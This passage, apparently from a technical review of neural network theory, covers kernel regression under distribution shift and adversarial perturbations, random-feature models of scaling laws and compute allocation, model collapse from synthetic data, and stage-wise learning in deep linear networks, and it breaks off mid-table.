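For strings of 21 entries, getting the error below 0.25 requires at least 524,288 examples, a quarter of all possible strings. The bound holds for any fixed kernel of this type, so it limits lazy training, but it does not apply to networks whose features change.

Another computable failure is the error under distribution shift, a difference between the data a network was trained on and the data it meets in use. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Kernel Regression* (2021) derives an expression for this error that holds for any kernel. We can see why it exists from the results above. Kernel regression returns a function whose coefficient in mode $i$ is $L_iv_i$ on average and varies between training sets with variance $EL_i^2/n$, where $E$ is the ordinary test error. A shift changes how large the modes are, and how far they overlap, on the new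 inputs. If $O_{ij}$ is the average of $\phi_i\phi_j$ over the new distribution, the expected error there is

$$E_{\text{shift}} = \sum_{i,j}(1-L_i)(1-L_j)\,v_iv_j\,O_{ij} + \frac{E}{n}\sum_i L_i^2\,O_{ii}$$

The kernel with 111 modes described earlier was fitted to 15 noiseless examples, with a target in the middle group. If the hundred weakest modes have ten times their former mean square on new data and nothing else changes, the error rises from 0.35 to 0.52, even though the target contains none of those modes and its size stays the same. The fit to the 15 examples includes small spurious amounts of the weak modes, which added little error on the original distribution but are magnified on the new data. A test on the original distribution would not reveal this problem.

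*Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Kernel Regression* also shows that a mismatch can help. With a linear kernel, restricting the training data to fewer dimensions can improve generalisation and can move the double-descent peak. All such calculations require knowing the new distribution in advance, but in practice the dangerous shifts are usually ones nobody has described yet.

A third kind of failure, which also occurs in the kernel limit, is the adversarial example, an input with a small, deliberately chosen change that flips the network's output. A kernel predictor is a weighted sum of terms $K(x,x_i)$, so we can calculate its slope with respect to the input and change every pixel slightly in the harmful direction. *What Can the Neural Tangent Kernel Tell Us About Adversarial Robustness?* (2022) constructs perturbations this way, using the gradients of the NTK with respect to the input.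 Tiny changes can be enough because an image has so many pixels. A 32 by 32 colour image contains 3,072 numbers. If the slope along each is 0.03, changing every number by 0.01 in the harmful direction moves the output by about 0.9. Adversarial vulnerability therefore does not require learned features or any departure from linear training.

We can also estimate how steep a trained predictor will be. Simon, Dickens and colleagues derived a formula for its average squared slope and confirmed it on spheres of increasing dimension. The learned function was not much steeper than the target in high dimension, as one might have expected given that many researchers believe high dimension makes adversarial examples inevitable. But an average over inputs and directions is a poor guide to the steepest direction at one particular input, which is the one an attacker looks for.

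## Random features and power-law data as a model of scaling laws

Random-feature models replace a neural network with a fixed set of random functions of the input, and training adjusts only the weights that combine them. The formula for kernel regression relates test error to the number of training examples. Random-feature models also let theorists vary model size and training time, which engineers have to choose in practice. If the data have power-law statistics, the loss falls as a power of each of these three quantities, and the exponents determine how best to allocate a fixed amount of compute.

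*A Solvable Model of Neural Scaling Laws* (Maloney, Roberts and Sully, 2022) solved a model of this kind in the fully trained case. The loss fell with the same exponent in the number of parameters as in the number of examples, until it levelled off where the power law in the data ended. *A Dynamical Model of Neural Scaling Laws* (Bordelon, Atanasov and Pehlevan, 2024) added training time, which has its own exponent.

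### The model

An infinitely wide network in the lazy regime has a kernel with modes $\phi_k$ and eigenvalues $\lambda_k$. Bordelon and colleagues represent a finite network by $N$ features, each a random mixture of these modes:

$$g_j(x) = \sum_k A_{jk}\sqrt{\lambda_k}\,\phi_k(x), \qquad f(x) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{N}}\sum_{j=1}^{N} w_j\,g_j(x)$$

The $A_{jk}$ are independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1. They stay fixed while gradient flow adjusts the weights $w_j$ to fit $P$ training examples. As $N$ grows, the kernel of these features approaches that of the infinitely wide network. A real finite-width network mixes the modes in a more complicated way, and its mixing matrix is generally unknown.

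The target function is $\sum_k v_k\phi_k(x)$, and the model assumes two power laws:

$$\lambda_k \propto k^{-b}, \qquad v_k^2 \propto k^{-a}$$

A large $b$ means that most of the kernel's strength lies in the first few modes, and a large $a$ means the same for the target. Kernels measured on image datasets roughly follow power laws, but the model does not explain why.

When $N$ and $P$ are large, the loss hardly depends on which random numbers or examples we drew. Bordelon and colleagues calculate the whole loss curve with dynamical mean-field theory, a method from physics that replaces the interactions among many variables with a few averages. The exponents also follow from a much shorter argument.

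### Three limits on the number of modes

At any point in training, the model has learned roughly the first $k_*$ modes and none of the others. The loss is the part of the target that remains:

$$L \approx \sum_{k>k_*} v_k^2 \approx k_*^{-(a-1)}$$

Three things limit $k_*$. A model with $N$ features can represent only $N$ independent functions, so $k_*$ is at most proportional to $N$. In the same way, $P$ examples pin down at most $P$ directions. Time enters through the learning speeds. The model learns mode $k$ after a time of about $1/\lambda_k$, which grows as $k^b$. After a time $t$ it has therefore learned about $t^{1/b}$ modes. When only one of the three holds the model back, the loss follows

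$$L \propto t^{-(a-1)/b}, \qquad L \propto N^{-(a-1)}, \qquad L \propto P^{-(a-1)}$$

The last two exponents cannot exceed $2b$, but this cap matters only for very easy targets, which Bordelon and colleagues say are rare in natural data.

They simulated a case with $b = 1.25$ and $a = 1.5$. Mode 100 then takes about 316 times as long to learn as mode 1, and mode 1,000 takes about 5,600 times as long. The loss falls as $t^{-0.4}$ when training time limits it, as $N^{-0.5}$ when the number of parameters does, and as $P^{-0.5}$ when the amount of data does. Doubling the training time in the first case cuts the loss by 24%, and doubling the parameters in the second cuts it by 29%. The simulated curves followed the theory closely.

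These exponents describe late training. Early in training, the loss of a finite model differs from that of an infinitely wide one by an amount proportional to $1/N$ for any task, and the corresponding difference for $P$ is proportional to $1/P$. Someone who measures the benefit of width this early will therefore find an exponent of 1 regardless of the data.

The theory also covers ensembling, which means averaging the outputs of several models with different random initializations. Averaging removes the error that comes from a particular random mixture, but an ensemble of small models still misses most of the modes that each one misses, so a single larger model does better for the same compute.

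The other is training repeatedly on the same examples. The gap between training and test loss starts near zero and grows gradually, more slowly for a larger dataset. Once $N$ exceeds $P$, the training loss goes to zero while the test loss levels off.

Kramp, Lindner and Helias (2026), in *Dynamics of neural scaling laws in random feature regression*, extended the dynamical theory to include weight decay and noise in the weight updates. Their student has the same features as the target, so model size imposes no separate limit. They found that a finite dataset makes each mode's progress depend on its own past, which slows learning. With noise, the test error falls to a minimum and then rises, because the error from unlearned modes shrinks while random fluctuations in the weights build up. In their equations, the best time to stop training depends on how quickly the eigenvalues decay and how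 strong the weight decay is.

### Dividing a computing budget

Each training step costs an amount of computation roughly proportional to the number of parameters, so the total is $C = Nt$. It would be wasteful to build a model with room for modes that it has no time to learn, or to keep training one that has already learned all it can hold. The best division brings both limits to the same mode, which requires $t \propto N^b$. Substituting this into $C = Nt$ gives

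$$t \propto C^{\,b/(1+b)}, \qquad N \propto C^{\,1/(1+b)}, \qquad L \propto C^{-(a-1)/(1+b)}$$

With $b = 1.25$ and $a = 1.5$, steps should grow as $C^{0.56}$ and parameters as $C^{0.44}$, and the loss then falls as $C^{-0.22}$. Ten times as much compute allows 3.6 times as many steps and 2.8 times as many parameters, and reduces the loss by 40%. Halving the loss takes about 23 times as much compute.

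The division depends on $b$ but not on $a$. The eigenvalues of an infinite set of modes have a finite sum only if $b > 1$, so steps should grow faster than parameters. The two grow at the same rate only in the limit $b \to 1$.

In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), the best-known measurement of this division for language models, Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind concluded that parameters and training tokens should grow about equally, each roughly as $C^{0.5}$. If every step uses the same amount of fresh text, tokens are proportional to steps, so we can compare the two results directly. Bordelon and colleagues see support for their theory in small departures from an equal split in Hoffmann's results, and in larger ones for fully connected networks trained on images.

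The language data are too imprecise to confirm the predicted asymmetry. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* refitted Hoffmann and colleagues' measurements in two ways. A standard formula gave exponents of 0.513 for parameters and 0.487 for tokens, while a more flexible fit gave 0.482 and 0.504, so which of the two should grow faster depends on the fit. In the random-feature model, these parameter exponents correspond to $b = 0.95$ and $b = 1.07$, so the data are consistent with $b$ close to 1.

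Kaplan and colleagues had earlier recommended a different split, with parameters growing as $C^{0.73}$ and data as $C^{0.27}$. Part of the difference comes from how parameters are counted. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* reproduces both results with small two-layer networks. Counting the parameters that encode the vocabulary gives nearly equal growth, and leaving them out gives a parameter exponent of 0.742. In further experiments that scaled initial weights and learning rates differently, the exponents were about 0.42 for parameters and 0.58 for data, so the best split also depends on the training setup.

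An equal split does not require $b$ to be close to 1 either. In *4+3 Phases of Compute-Optimal Neural Scaling Laws* (2024), Paquette, Paquette, Xiao and Pennington analysed a similar model that includes the noise of stochastic gradient descent. They found four main phases, depending on how fast the kernel's eigenvalues and the target's coefficients decay. The phase determines whether the model's capacity, the noise or the distortion caused by random mixing limits the loss, and this changes the best allocation. In some phases, the best number of parameters grows as $C^{1/2}$ whatever the precise exponents, so observing an equal split tells us little about the spectrum.

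Developers often train smaller models for longer than any of these rules recommend, because the rules minimise the compute used in training and don't count the compute needed to run the model afterwards. In 2024, Meta trained the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens, or nearly 1,900 for each parameter, compared with about 20 under Hoffmann and colleagues' rule.

Data may become a tighter limit than compute. Chen, Vegesna and colleagues (2026), in *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents*, note that compute is growing faster than the supply of high-quality text and expect more training to repeat the same text. In the random-feature model, the loss then levels off at a value that depends on $P$, and adding steps or parameters doesn't lower it much further.

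### When the features change

Bordelon and colleagues also tested whether they could predict a compute exponent from a kernel. They used a residual network (a convolutional network with connections that skip layers) trained to tell animate from inanimate objects in CIFAR-5M. At the start of training, the eigenvalues of the network's kernel fell as $k^{-2.0}$, and the share of the target beyond mode $k$ fell as $k^{-0.15}$. These exponents give $b = 2.0$ and $a = 1.15$, so the predicted loss falls as $C^{-0.05}$.

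The linearised network followed this prediction very well. It also learned extremely slowly, since halving a loss that falls as $C^{-0.05}$ takes about a million times as much compute. Ordinary networks of the same design, whose features could change, improved substantially faster with compute. Their kernels kept changing throughout training. Vyas and colleagues had found a similar gap between networks and kernels when they varied the amount of data.

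*How Feature Learning Can Improve Neural Scaling Laws* extends the model to features that adapt during training. The effect depends on whether the task is hard for the initial kernel, meaning that $\sum_k v_k^2/\lambda_k$ is infinite, which here means $a < b+1$. On hard tasks, feature learning changes the time exponent from $\beta = (a-1)/b$ to $2\beta/(1+\beta)$. In the worked example, the loss then falls as $t^{-0.57}$ instead of $t^{-0.4}$. The model with fixed random features therefore underestimates how fast the loss falls on hard tasks, which are the slowest to learn. For easier tasks, the exponent stays the same.

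Language models also learn features, and text does not come with a known list of modes. *Exact Scaling Laws for a Random-Features Bigram Model* (October 2026) brings random features closer to language by predicting each word from the one before it. It reports that experiments on synthetic and natural text support its predicted dependence on width, but its representations of words are still random and fixed. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026), a wider review, notes that none of the solvable analyses it covers treats the transformer, the architecture of most current language models and the one on which researchers first documented these scaling laws. Several groups have therefore looked elsewhere for the exponents.

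### Other explanations of the exponents

Cagnetta and colleagues base their prediction on the statistics of text and do not need a spectrum. The prediction relies on fast learning within the usable context, which they do not expect of kernels. Their result is therefore an alternative to the random-feature model rather than a source for its missing numbers.

For TinyStories, Cagnetta and colleagues predicted an exponent between 0.172 and 0.198. Fitting the first five points of the measured curve gave 0.177 to 0.195, which is within the predicted range. Fitting all twelve gave 0.149 to 0.175, which barely overlaps it. They had expected the prediction to break down as the usable context approached the longest context the model could accept. On WikiText, the whole measured curve agreed with the prediction.

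A second test is harder to pass by accident. Cagnetta and colleagues split the loss into curves, one for each context length $n$. Their theory predicts that these curves should coincide when we divide the amount of data by $n^{2\beta}$ and multiply the loss by $n^\gamma$, using the exponents they measured in the text. Most of the curves did coincide. One kind of transformer fitted better with $\beta$ at about 0.65, outside the measured range of $0.88 \pm 0.06$, and they don't explain why.

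However, the loss can follow a power law even when the training data contains none. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* trained two-layer transformers to predict the next point in random walks. The walks moved among about 8,000 points joined by 50,000 random links, and each available link was equally likely to be chosen. Neither the links nor the walks contained a power law. The loss still fell as a power of model size, with an average exponent of 1.03, and as a power of the amount of data, with an average exponent of 0.75. The mean squared error of a power-law fit was about 7 times smaller than that of an exponential fit for model size, and 24 times smaller for data.

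Counting how often each move occurs would give a loss whose gap above its floor shrinks in inverse proportion to the amount of data, which is an exponent of 1. The transformer's exponent is lower, at 0.75, so it must partly reflect the learner. The experiment undermines the common argument that scaling laws in language must come from the power law in word frequencies. It does not rule out the random-feature model, which assumes power laws in the kernel's modes, because those modes could follow power laws even where the data do not.

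The same experiments then used data progressively closer to real text. On sequences from a table of word pairs, the model-size exponent averaged 0.98. It fell to 0.55 on text from a one-layer transformer and to about 0.50 on text from a two-layer one. Over the same range, the data exponent fell much less, from 0.55 to 0.46. The paper does not derive this trend.

Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, propose a geometric reason why wider models have lower loss. A language model has to represent tens of thousands of tokens, and many more concepts, as vectors with a few thousand entries. These vectors can't all be perpendicular, so they overlap, which researchers call superposition. The typical squared overlap between two vectors in $m$ dimensions is about $1/m$. If the overlaps cause the errors, the loss above its floor should fall as $1/m$.

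They tested this in a toy network that compresses a long list of features into $m$ numbers and then reconstructs the list. They used weight decay to control the amount of superposition. When superposition was weak, the network stored only the most common features, and its loss was the total frequency of the rest. If the feature of rank $i$ has frequency $i^{-\alpha}$, this loss falls as a power of $m$ with exponent $\alpha - 1$, the same kind of result as in the random-feature model. When superposition was strong, the exponent was close to 1 whether the frequencies fell as a power law, exponentially or linearly. It exceeded 1 only when a few features were far more common than the others.

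Language is a good test of the two regimes because token frequencies have an exponent of about 1. Weak superposition would then give a width exponent near zero, so width would bring almost no benefit. Liu and colleagues fitted an exponent of $0.91 \pm 0.04$ to four families of open models with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters, and inferred $0.88 \pm 0.06$ from Hoffmann and colleagues' models. Both values are about two standard errors below 1, so the agreement is good but not exact. Depth grows along with width in these models, so the width exponent also includes any contribution from depth.

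Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, turned this result into a broader claim about all language models of the present kind. In their formula, the loss above its floor $L_0$ has three parts:

$$L - L_0 = A\,\tau^{-1/3} + B\,m^{-1} + G\,\ell^{-1}$$

Here $\tau$ is training time adjusted for the learning rate, $m$ is width, $\ell$ is depth, and $A$, $B$ and $G$ are coefficients. They attribute the exponent 1/3 to the softmax, which turns a network's scores into probabilities, and the $1/\ell$ term to layers that each reduce the error independently. Changing the data or the architecture should change only the coefficients.

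A model of width $m$ and depth $\ell$ has about $N = 12m^2\ell$ parameters. For a fixed $N$, the best shape keeps width proportional to depth, so both grow as $N^{1/3}$ and the loss falls as $N^{-1/3}$. The loss falls with the same exponent in the amount of data if each training step uses fresh text. Parameters and data should then grow in equal proportion as compute $C$ increases, and the loss should fall as $C^{-1/6}$, or about $C^{-0.17}$. The standard refit of Hoffmann and colleagues' data in *On the origin of neural scaling laws* gives exponents of 0.35 for parameters, 0.37 for data and 0.18 for compute.

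The agreement is impressive for such a short formula. But Liu and Gore knew the target values in advance, and in their main fits they fixed the exponents and adjusted only the coefficients. They also excluded models with too little training. For one model family, they describe the evidence on width and depth as less conclusive than the evidence on time.

An exponent of 1/3 for data seems to contradict the values of 0.14 to 0.19 that Cagnetta and colleagues predicted and measured. Part of the disagreement may come from curve fitting, since Cagnetta and colleagues fitted straight lines to the total loss on logarithmic axes, whereas Liu and Gore subtracted a floor first. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* found that leaving out the floor cut a fitted exponent nearly in half for one family of language models. The experiments also differ in whether training repeats the data. It is therefore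 unclear whether the exponent really changes from one body of text to another, and measuring both texts with the same fitting method would help test this.

*Implicit bias produces neural scaling laws in learning curves* (D'Amico, Bocchi and Negri, 2025) plots test error against a measure of the size of the weights, $\lambda$, instead of against training time. Implicit bias is the tendency of gradient descent to reach some solutions rather than others that fit the data equally well. In classification with the usual loss, the weights keep growing during training. Early in training, the error fell as $\lambda^{-\gamma_1}$ for every dataset size $P$. The value of $\lambda$ with the lowest error grew as $P^{\gamma_2}$, so the lowest error falls as $P^{-\gamma_1\gamma_2}$.

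For a perceptron, a single-layer network, they calculated $\gamma_1 = 1/2$ and $\gamma_2 = 1$, so the error should fall as $P^{-1/2}$. The inputs were random and had no power-law spectrum. They then measured both exponents for three architectures on three image datasets. Each cell below gives the product $\gamma_1\gamma_2$, followed by the exponent fitted directly.

| Dataset | Convolutional network | Residual network | Vision transformer |
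|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.60, 0.55 | 0.57, 0.69 | 0.47, 0.54 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.28, 0.25 | 0.54, 0.56 | 0.23, 0.21 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.16, 0.16 | 0.31, 0.37 | 0.14, 0.12 |

D'Amico and colleagues consider all nine pairs compatible, although two of the gaps are at least twice the estimated error. They obtained both factors from the training runs whose final exponent they wanted to explain, so the table shows that one regularity follows from two others but does not forecast the exponent. The agreement also depends on the measure of weight size, since four other measures gave products that disagreed with the fitted exponents.

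### How architecture changes the exponents

The table also shows that the exponent depends on the network. On CIFAR-10, the residual network's error has an exponent more than twice as large as the vision transformer's. The random-feature model allows for this because a different architecture has a different kernel, and so different values of $a$ and $b$. *Coupled Scaling* (2026) lists other examples, including networks that predict the forces between atoms. Building the symmetries of the task into these networks changed their exponents for parameters, data and compute.

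For language models, researchers had mostly believed that a better architecture lowers the whole curve without making it steeper. Chen and colleagues challenged this in September 2026. They compared several designs based on a transformer with a core block of layers that could run more than once. The most successful design started training with fewer passes through the core and added more later, each with its own weights. For each design, they fitted a separate recipe for how model size, data and training settings should grow with compute, because badly scaled settings can make a design appear to scale worse than it does.

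At $10^{20}$ arithmetic operations, a standard transformer needed 1.55 times as much compute as the growing network to reach the same loss. The ratio was 1.36 if all passes shared weights. It was 1.25 for a network that did not grow but rescaled its internal signal between blocks and added back an earlier one. These ratios increased with scale, as expected if the exponents differ. Chen and colleagues then trained a growing network with 7.4 billion parameters, using 8 times the largest compute in their fits. Its loss lay on the predicted curve, and the ratio had risen to 1.8.

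The change in the exponent is small. Chen and colleagues project a ratio of 2.7 at $10^{25}$ operations, which corresponds to an exponent only about 5% larger if both designs approach the same floor. This projection extends almost four orders of magnitude beyond their largest run. They report that their model matched a 13-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 on a set of benchmarks with about 20 times less compute, but most of that gain must come from other improvements made since 2020, when GPT-3 was released.

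Even a small change in the exponent conflicts with the strongest form of Liu and Gore's claim that architectural details affect only the coefficients. They expect that sufficiently different designs could have other exponents, so treating growth during training as such a design could reconcile the results with their claim. The theory would then need a criterion, set in advance, for which changes count as details.

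The optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight updates, may also affect the scaling exponent. Ramani and Jain (2026), in *On the Optimizer Dependence of Neural Scaling Laws*, trained random-feature models with five optimisers. For a spectrum like that of language, the loss fell as $N^{-0.12}$ with gradient descent and as $N^{-0.31}$ with the natural gradient, a method that rescales each update to even out the learning speeds. They leave open whether this carries over to large language models, where the evidence so far points to a smaller effect. Chen and colleagues cite work in which Muon, a newer optimiser, made training about 40% more compute-efficient across scales, which improves the coefficient but not the exponent.

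### Model collapse

Random features also help explain model collapse, the degradation of models that train on the output of earlier models. Suppose a first model trains on $P_0$ real examples and learns roughly $P_0$ modes, and a second model trains on labels from the first. These labels contain no information about the modes that the first model missed, so however many the second model receives, its loss stops following the scaling law and plateaus at about $P_0^{-(a-1)}$.

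*A Tale of Tails* (Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues, 2024) makes this argument for a simple learner that memorises items whose frequencies follow a power law. Each generation of the learner trains on the previous one's output and loses some of the rare items, which later generations cannot recover. The paper also reports a loss of scaling in a transformer trained on arithmetic and in experiments with text generated by Llama 2.

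Later that year, in *Strong Model Collapse*, Dohmatob and colleagues used random projections like those of the model above to study mixtures of real and synthetic data. They found that even one synthetic example in a thousand can stop the loss from falling as the dataset grows. The reason is easiest to see in a model that is large enough to fit anything. Let a fixed fraction $p$ of the labels come from an earlier model $f_1$ and the rest from the true function $f^*$. With unlimited data, least-squares training converges to the average label, $(1-p)f^* + p f_1$, and so

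$$E_\infty = p^2 E_1$$

where $E_1$ is the error of the earlier model. The plateau exists for any $p$ above zero, but its height depends strongly on $p$. If half the data are synthetic, the error cannot fall below a quarter of $E_1$. If one example in a thousand is synthetic, the limit is a millionth of $E_1$, which would rarely matter in practice. Dohmatob and colleagues also found that a larger model can make the collapse worse, up to the interpolation threshold. Beyond the threshold, extra size may reduce the damage but does not remove it.

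The prediction has held up best under the conditions the theory assumes. Gerstgrasser and colleagues tested those conditions in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), using language models and generators of molecules and images. Performance deteriorated when each generation's output replaced all earlier data. Adding the output to all earlier data, including the real data, stopped the deterioration.

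Linear regression shows why. If each generation's output replaces the data, every generation adds the same error $e$, and the total after $n$ generations is $ne$. If the data accumulate, the output of generation $i$ makes up about $1/i$ of the dataset and adds an error of $e/i^2$. The total then never exceeds about $1.64e$, however many generations follow. This is consistent with *Strong Model Collapse*, because a bounded error need not approach zero.

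Language models have continued to improve as machine-written text has spread across the web, so the most pessimistic reading of the theory was wrong. The theory assumes that nobody checks the synthetic data, but developers can discard wrong answers or use text from a stronger model than the one they are training. Both methods add information that the model being trained would not otherwise have. Chen and colleagues mention HRM-Text, a one-billion-parameter model that was trained on 40 billion real and synthetic tokens for about $1,500 and was competitive on reasoning benchmarks with open models two to seven times its size. Its training data consisted of instructions paired with responses, so the result does not isolate the effect of synthetic data, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that any substantial amount of such data ruins a model.

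## Deep linear networks and learning in stages

Deep linear networks are neural networks without the nonlinear rule, so each layer only multiplies its input by a matrix of weights. Their output is linear in the input but not in the weights, the reverse of a linearised network. They can represent only linear functions, but their features change during training, and in some cases theorists can solve the whole course of training exactly. In these solutions, the network learns in stages, with long periods of little progress between sudden drops in the loss.

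### A linear function learned nonlinearly

The smallest example has one weight in each of two layers and computes $f(x) = qpx$. A single weight could compute the same function, but training adjusts $p$ and $q$ separately, and the gradient for each is proportional to the other. If both are close to zero, both change slowly, even when the error is large.

The exact solution for full matrices comes from Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*. Their network is $f(x) = W_2W_1x$, and they assume whitened inputs, which are uncorrelated and all have variance 1. The data then affect training only through the matrix $C$ of correlations between the correct outputs and the inputs. Gradient flow on half the mean squared error gives

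$$\frac{dW_1}{dt} = W_2^{\top}(C - W_2W_1), \qquad \frac{dW_2}{dt} = (C - W_2W_1)W_1^{\top}$$

A singular value decomposition splits $C$ into modes, $C = \sum_k s_k u_k v_k^{\top}$. Each mode links a pattern $v_k$ in the input to a pattern $u_k$ in the output, and the singular value $s_k$ measures the strength of the link.

Saxe and colleagues also assume that the initial weights line up with these modes. The first layer maps $v_k$ to its own direction in the hidden layer with strength $p_k$, and the second layer maps that direction to $u_k$ with strength $q_k$. If the hidden directions are perpendicular, the modes never interact. For any one of them,

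$$\frac{dp}{dt} = q(s - pq), \qquad \frac{dq}{dt} = p(s - pq)$$

The network's own strength in this mode is $a = pq$, and the product rule gives $da/dt = (p^2+q^2)(s-a)$. The difference $p^2-q^2$ stays constant during training, so two layers that start equal stay equal. Then $p^2 = q^2 = a$, and

$$\frac{da}{dt} = 2a(s-a)$$

The factor $s-a$ is the remaining error. The factor $a$ comes from the second layer, and it makes growth slow when the mode is weak. From a small initial value $a_0$, the strength grows roughly exponentially at rate $2s$ and then levels off at $s$:

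$$a(t) = \frac{s}{1 + (s/a_0 - 1)\,e^{-2st}}$$

The mode reaches half its final strength at $t = \ln(s/a_0 - 1)/(2s)$, so the network learns strong modes first. In a single-layer network, $da/dt = s-a$ and every mode reaches half strength at $t \approx 0.69$, regardless of $s$. The labels affect how fast a deep linear network learns each mode, because $s$ measures how strongly the correct outputs vary with the inputs. They don't affect this speed in a linearised network, where it depends only on the inputs and the kernel.

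### Two modes and a plateau

If a task has two modes, $s = 4$ and $s = 1$, and both start at 0.001, they reach half strength at times of about 1.04 and 3.45.

| Time | Strength of mode with $s=4$ | Strength of mode with $s=1$ | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 8.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.003 | 8.28 |
| 1 | 1.71 | 0.007 | 3.12 |
| 1.5 | 3.90 | 0.02 | 0.49 |
| 2 | 4.00 | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| 3 | 4.00 | 0.29 | 0.25 |
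| 4 | 4.00 | 0.75 | 0.03 |
| 5 | 4.00 | 0.96 | 0.00 |

The loss falls by 94% between times 0.5 and 1.5, but by only 7% between 1.5 and 2. The second mode grows exponentially throughout, though an engineer might think from the loss curve that training had finished.

Smaller initial weights make the stages more distinct. If both modes start at a strength of one millionth, they reach half their final strength at 1.90 and 6.91, so the gap grows from 2.4 to 5.0. Each rise takes as long as before, and the stronger mode still needs 0.55 units of time to go from 10% to 90% of its final strength.

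Extra layers have a similar effect. With $L$ layers of equal strength, the same derivation gives $da/dt = L\,a^{2-2/L}(s-a)$. In a three-layer network with both modes starting at 0.001, the modes reach half strength at times of about 2.4 and 9.1. This delay comes from the small initial weights, not from depth alone. Saxe and colleagues found other initial weights for which even an extremely deep network learns only a fixed amount of time later than a shallow one.

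On a plateau, the weights are close to a saddle, a point where the gradient is zero but the loss still falls in some directions. There is a saddle wherever some modes are fully learned and the others are still at zero. Saxe and colleagues describe how the loss has no local minima except the global ones, so training can't get stuck in a worse minimum. If a network has fewer hidden units than the task has modes, it learns only the strongest modes, one for each hidden unit.

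Training is therefore biased toward low-rank solutions, which are made from few independent modes. If we stop training on the $k$th plateau after the first, the network computes the best rank-$k$ approximation to the target. This may help generalisation if the weak modes are mostly noise, a hypothesis Simon and colleagues mention in their review. They also list mini-batch noise and a penalty on large weights among the factors that strengthen this bias.

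### Stages in nonlinear networks

Saxe and colleagues compared their formula with simulations on 32 items, each described by 1,000 features. They generated the features along a branching tree, so that closely related items shared more of them. Linear networks with small random initial weights followed the predicted curves reasonably well, even though the weights did not line up with the modes. Networks with a smooth nonlinear rule, the hyperbolic tangent (tanh), also followed the curves reasonably well. The researchers cautioned that the match for tanh networks probably depends on the problem.

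In such data, the strongest modes separate the broadest categories, so the network learns to tell plants from animals before it can tell a robin from a canary. The review *Neural networks* (2023) describes later work in which deep linear networks qualitatively reproduced several patterns in how children learn concepts, including this progression from broad to fine distinctions.

Goldt, Advani and colleagues (2019), in *Generalisation dynamics of online learning in over-parameterised neural networks*, found that a network that is nonlinear throughout can also learn in stages. They trained a two-layer "student" to imitate a fixed "teacher" network, using each example once. At first, all the student's hidden units resembled all the teacher's units about equally, and the test error plateaued. Then each student unit specialised in one teacher unit, and the error fell exponentially. Their equations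 closely matched simulations with 784 inputs.

Image classifiers can show a more extreme preference for simple solutions. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020) trained networks of several architectures on inputs with several features, each enough to predict the label perfectly. The networks used only the simplest feature. Their classification stayed perfect when all the complex features were scrambled, but fell to guessing when the simple one was. The mode equation suggests one reason. Growth requires a remaining error, so once the simple feature has removed the error, nothing drives the network to learn the others and the last plateau never ends.

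*A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino et al., 2026) explains the same preference without following training over time. It treats a network as a compressor that minimizes the combined description length of its rule and the rule's errors. A complex rule lowers this total only if it shortens the description of the errors by more than the length it adds, and that reduction grows with the number of examples. More data should therefore move a network from simple shortcuts to complex features, and networks followed this progression on a partly synthetic benchmark. The deep linear model concerns the order of learning within one run, so the two accounts can both be correct. But when a network relies on a shortcut, the deep linear model suggests training longer, while the compression account suggests using more data.

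### Alternating gradient flows

Work since 2025 has tried to replace these separate cases with one account. Kunin, Marchetti and colleagues (2025), in *Alternating Gradient Flows*, consider two-layer networks with very small initial weights. At any time, some hidden units are active and the rest are dormant, too small to affect the output. Let $r(x)$ be the error that the active units leave and $f_i(x)$ the output of dormant unit $i$. The unit's utility is the average agreement between the two:

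$$U_i = \mathbb{E}_x\big[f_i(x)\cdot r(x)\big]$$

The approximation alternates between two steps. In the first, each dormant unit turns towards the direction of highest utility and grows at a rate that depends on its utility, while the loss stays flat. The first unit to reach a size of about 1 becomes active. In the second step, the active units together reduce the loss as far as they can, which causes the sudden drop. This leaves a new error, and the process repeats. The method predicts the order, timing and size of the drops.

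Kunin and colleagues applied it to four kinds of network:

- In diagonal linear networks, where each input has its own pair of weights, they proved that the approximation becomes exact as the initial weights shrink to zero.
- In fully connected linear networks, they conjectured a formula that also covers correlated inputs. Simulations agreed with it, but there is no proof.
- In a simplified transformer that learns linear regression from examples in its input, they recovered an earlier result that the network learns one principal direction of the data at a time.
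- In networks that square their hidden values and learn addition modulo $p$, they predicted the order in which the network acquires periodic features.

The last case was new. In their experiment, $p$ was 20 and a pattern of three waves, with Fourier coefficients of 10, 5 and 2.5, represented the numbers. According to the theory, the network should learn the waves in this order, and each wave should contribute its squared coefficient divided by $p$ to the loss. The loss should therefore start at 6.56, pause at 1.56 and 0.31, and end at zero. A network with 18 hidden units, trained by gradient descent, learned the waves in the predicted order, and the numerical approximation followed the course of training closely.

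The network trained on all 400 possible sums, so this experiment does not address grokking, which needs examples held out for testing. Kunin and colleagues also acknowledge that loss curves in practice often have no visible steps. They suggest that many small transitions could add up to a smooth curve, an idea developed further in theories of discrete skills.

### One mechanism across architectures

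In *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains a Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures*, Zhang, Saxe and Latham (2026) extended the account to convolutional networks and attention, the operation transformers use to combine information from different tokens. They call a function simple if it needs few units, where a unit can be a hidden neuron, a convolutional filter or an attention head. They proved that any solution of a narrow network reappears inside every wider one as a point with zero gradient, usually a saddle. They also proved that paths connect such points, and that along these paths the wide network behaves like a narrow one. If training stays close to these paths, it adds one or a few effective units at each stage.

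Training can stay close to them for either of two reasons. In linear networks, the data separate the stages, because modes with larger singular values grow faster in all units at once. In networks whose units are quadratic in their input weights, the initial weights separate the stages. A simplified version is $dv/dt = v^2$, where a small initial lead grows into a large one. If one unit starts at 0.001 and another at 0.0009, the second is still below 0.01 when the first reaches 1.

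Zhang and colleagues used this distinction to make predictions and checked them in simulations with three modes:

| Change | Linear network | Linear attention |
|---|---|---|
| More units | Little effect | Shorter plateaus |
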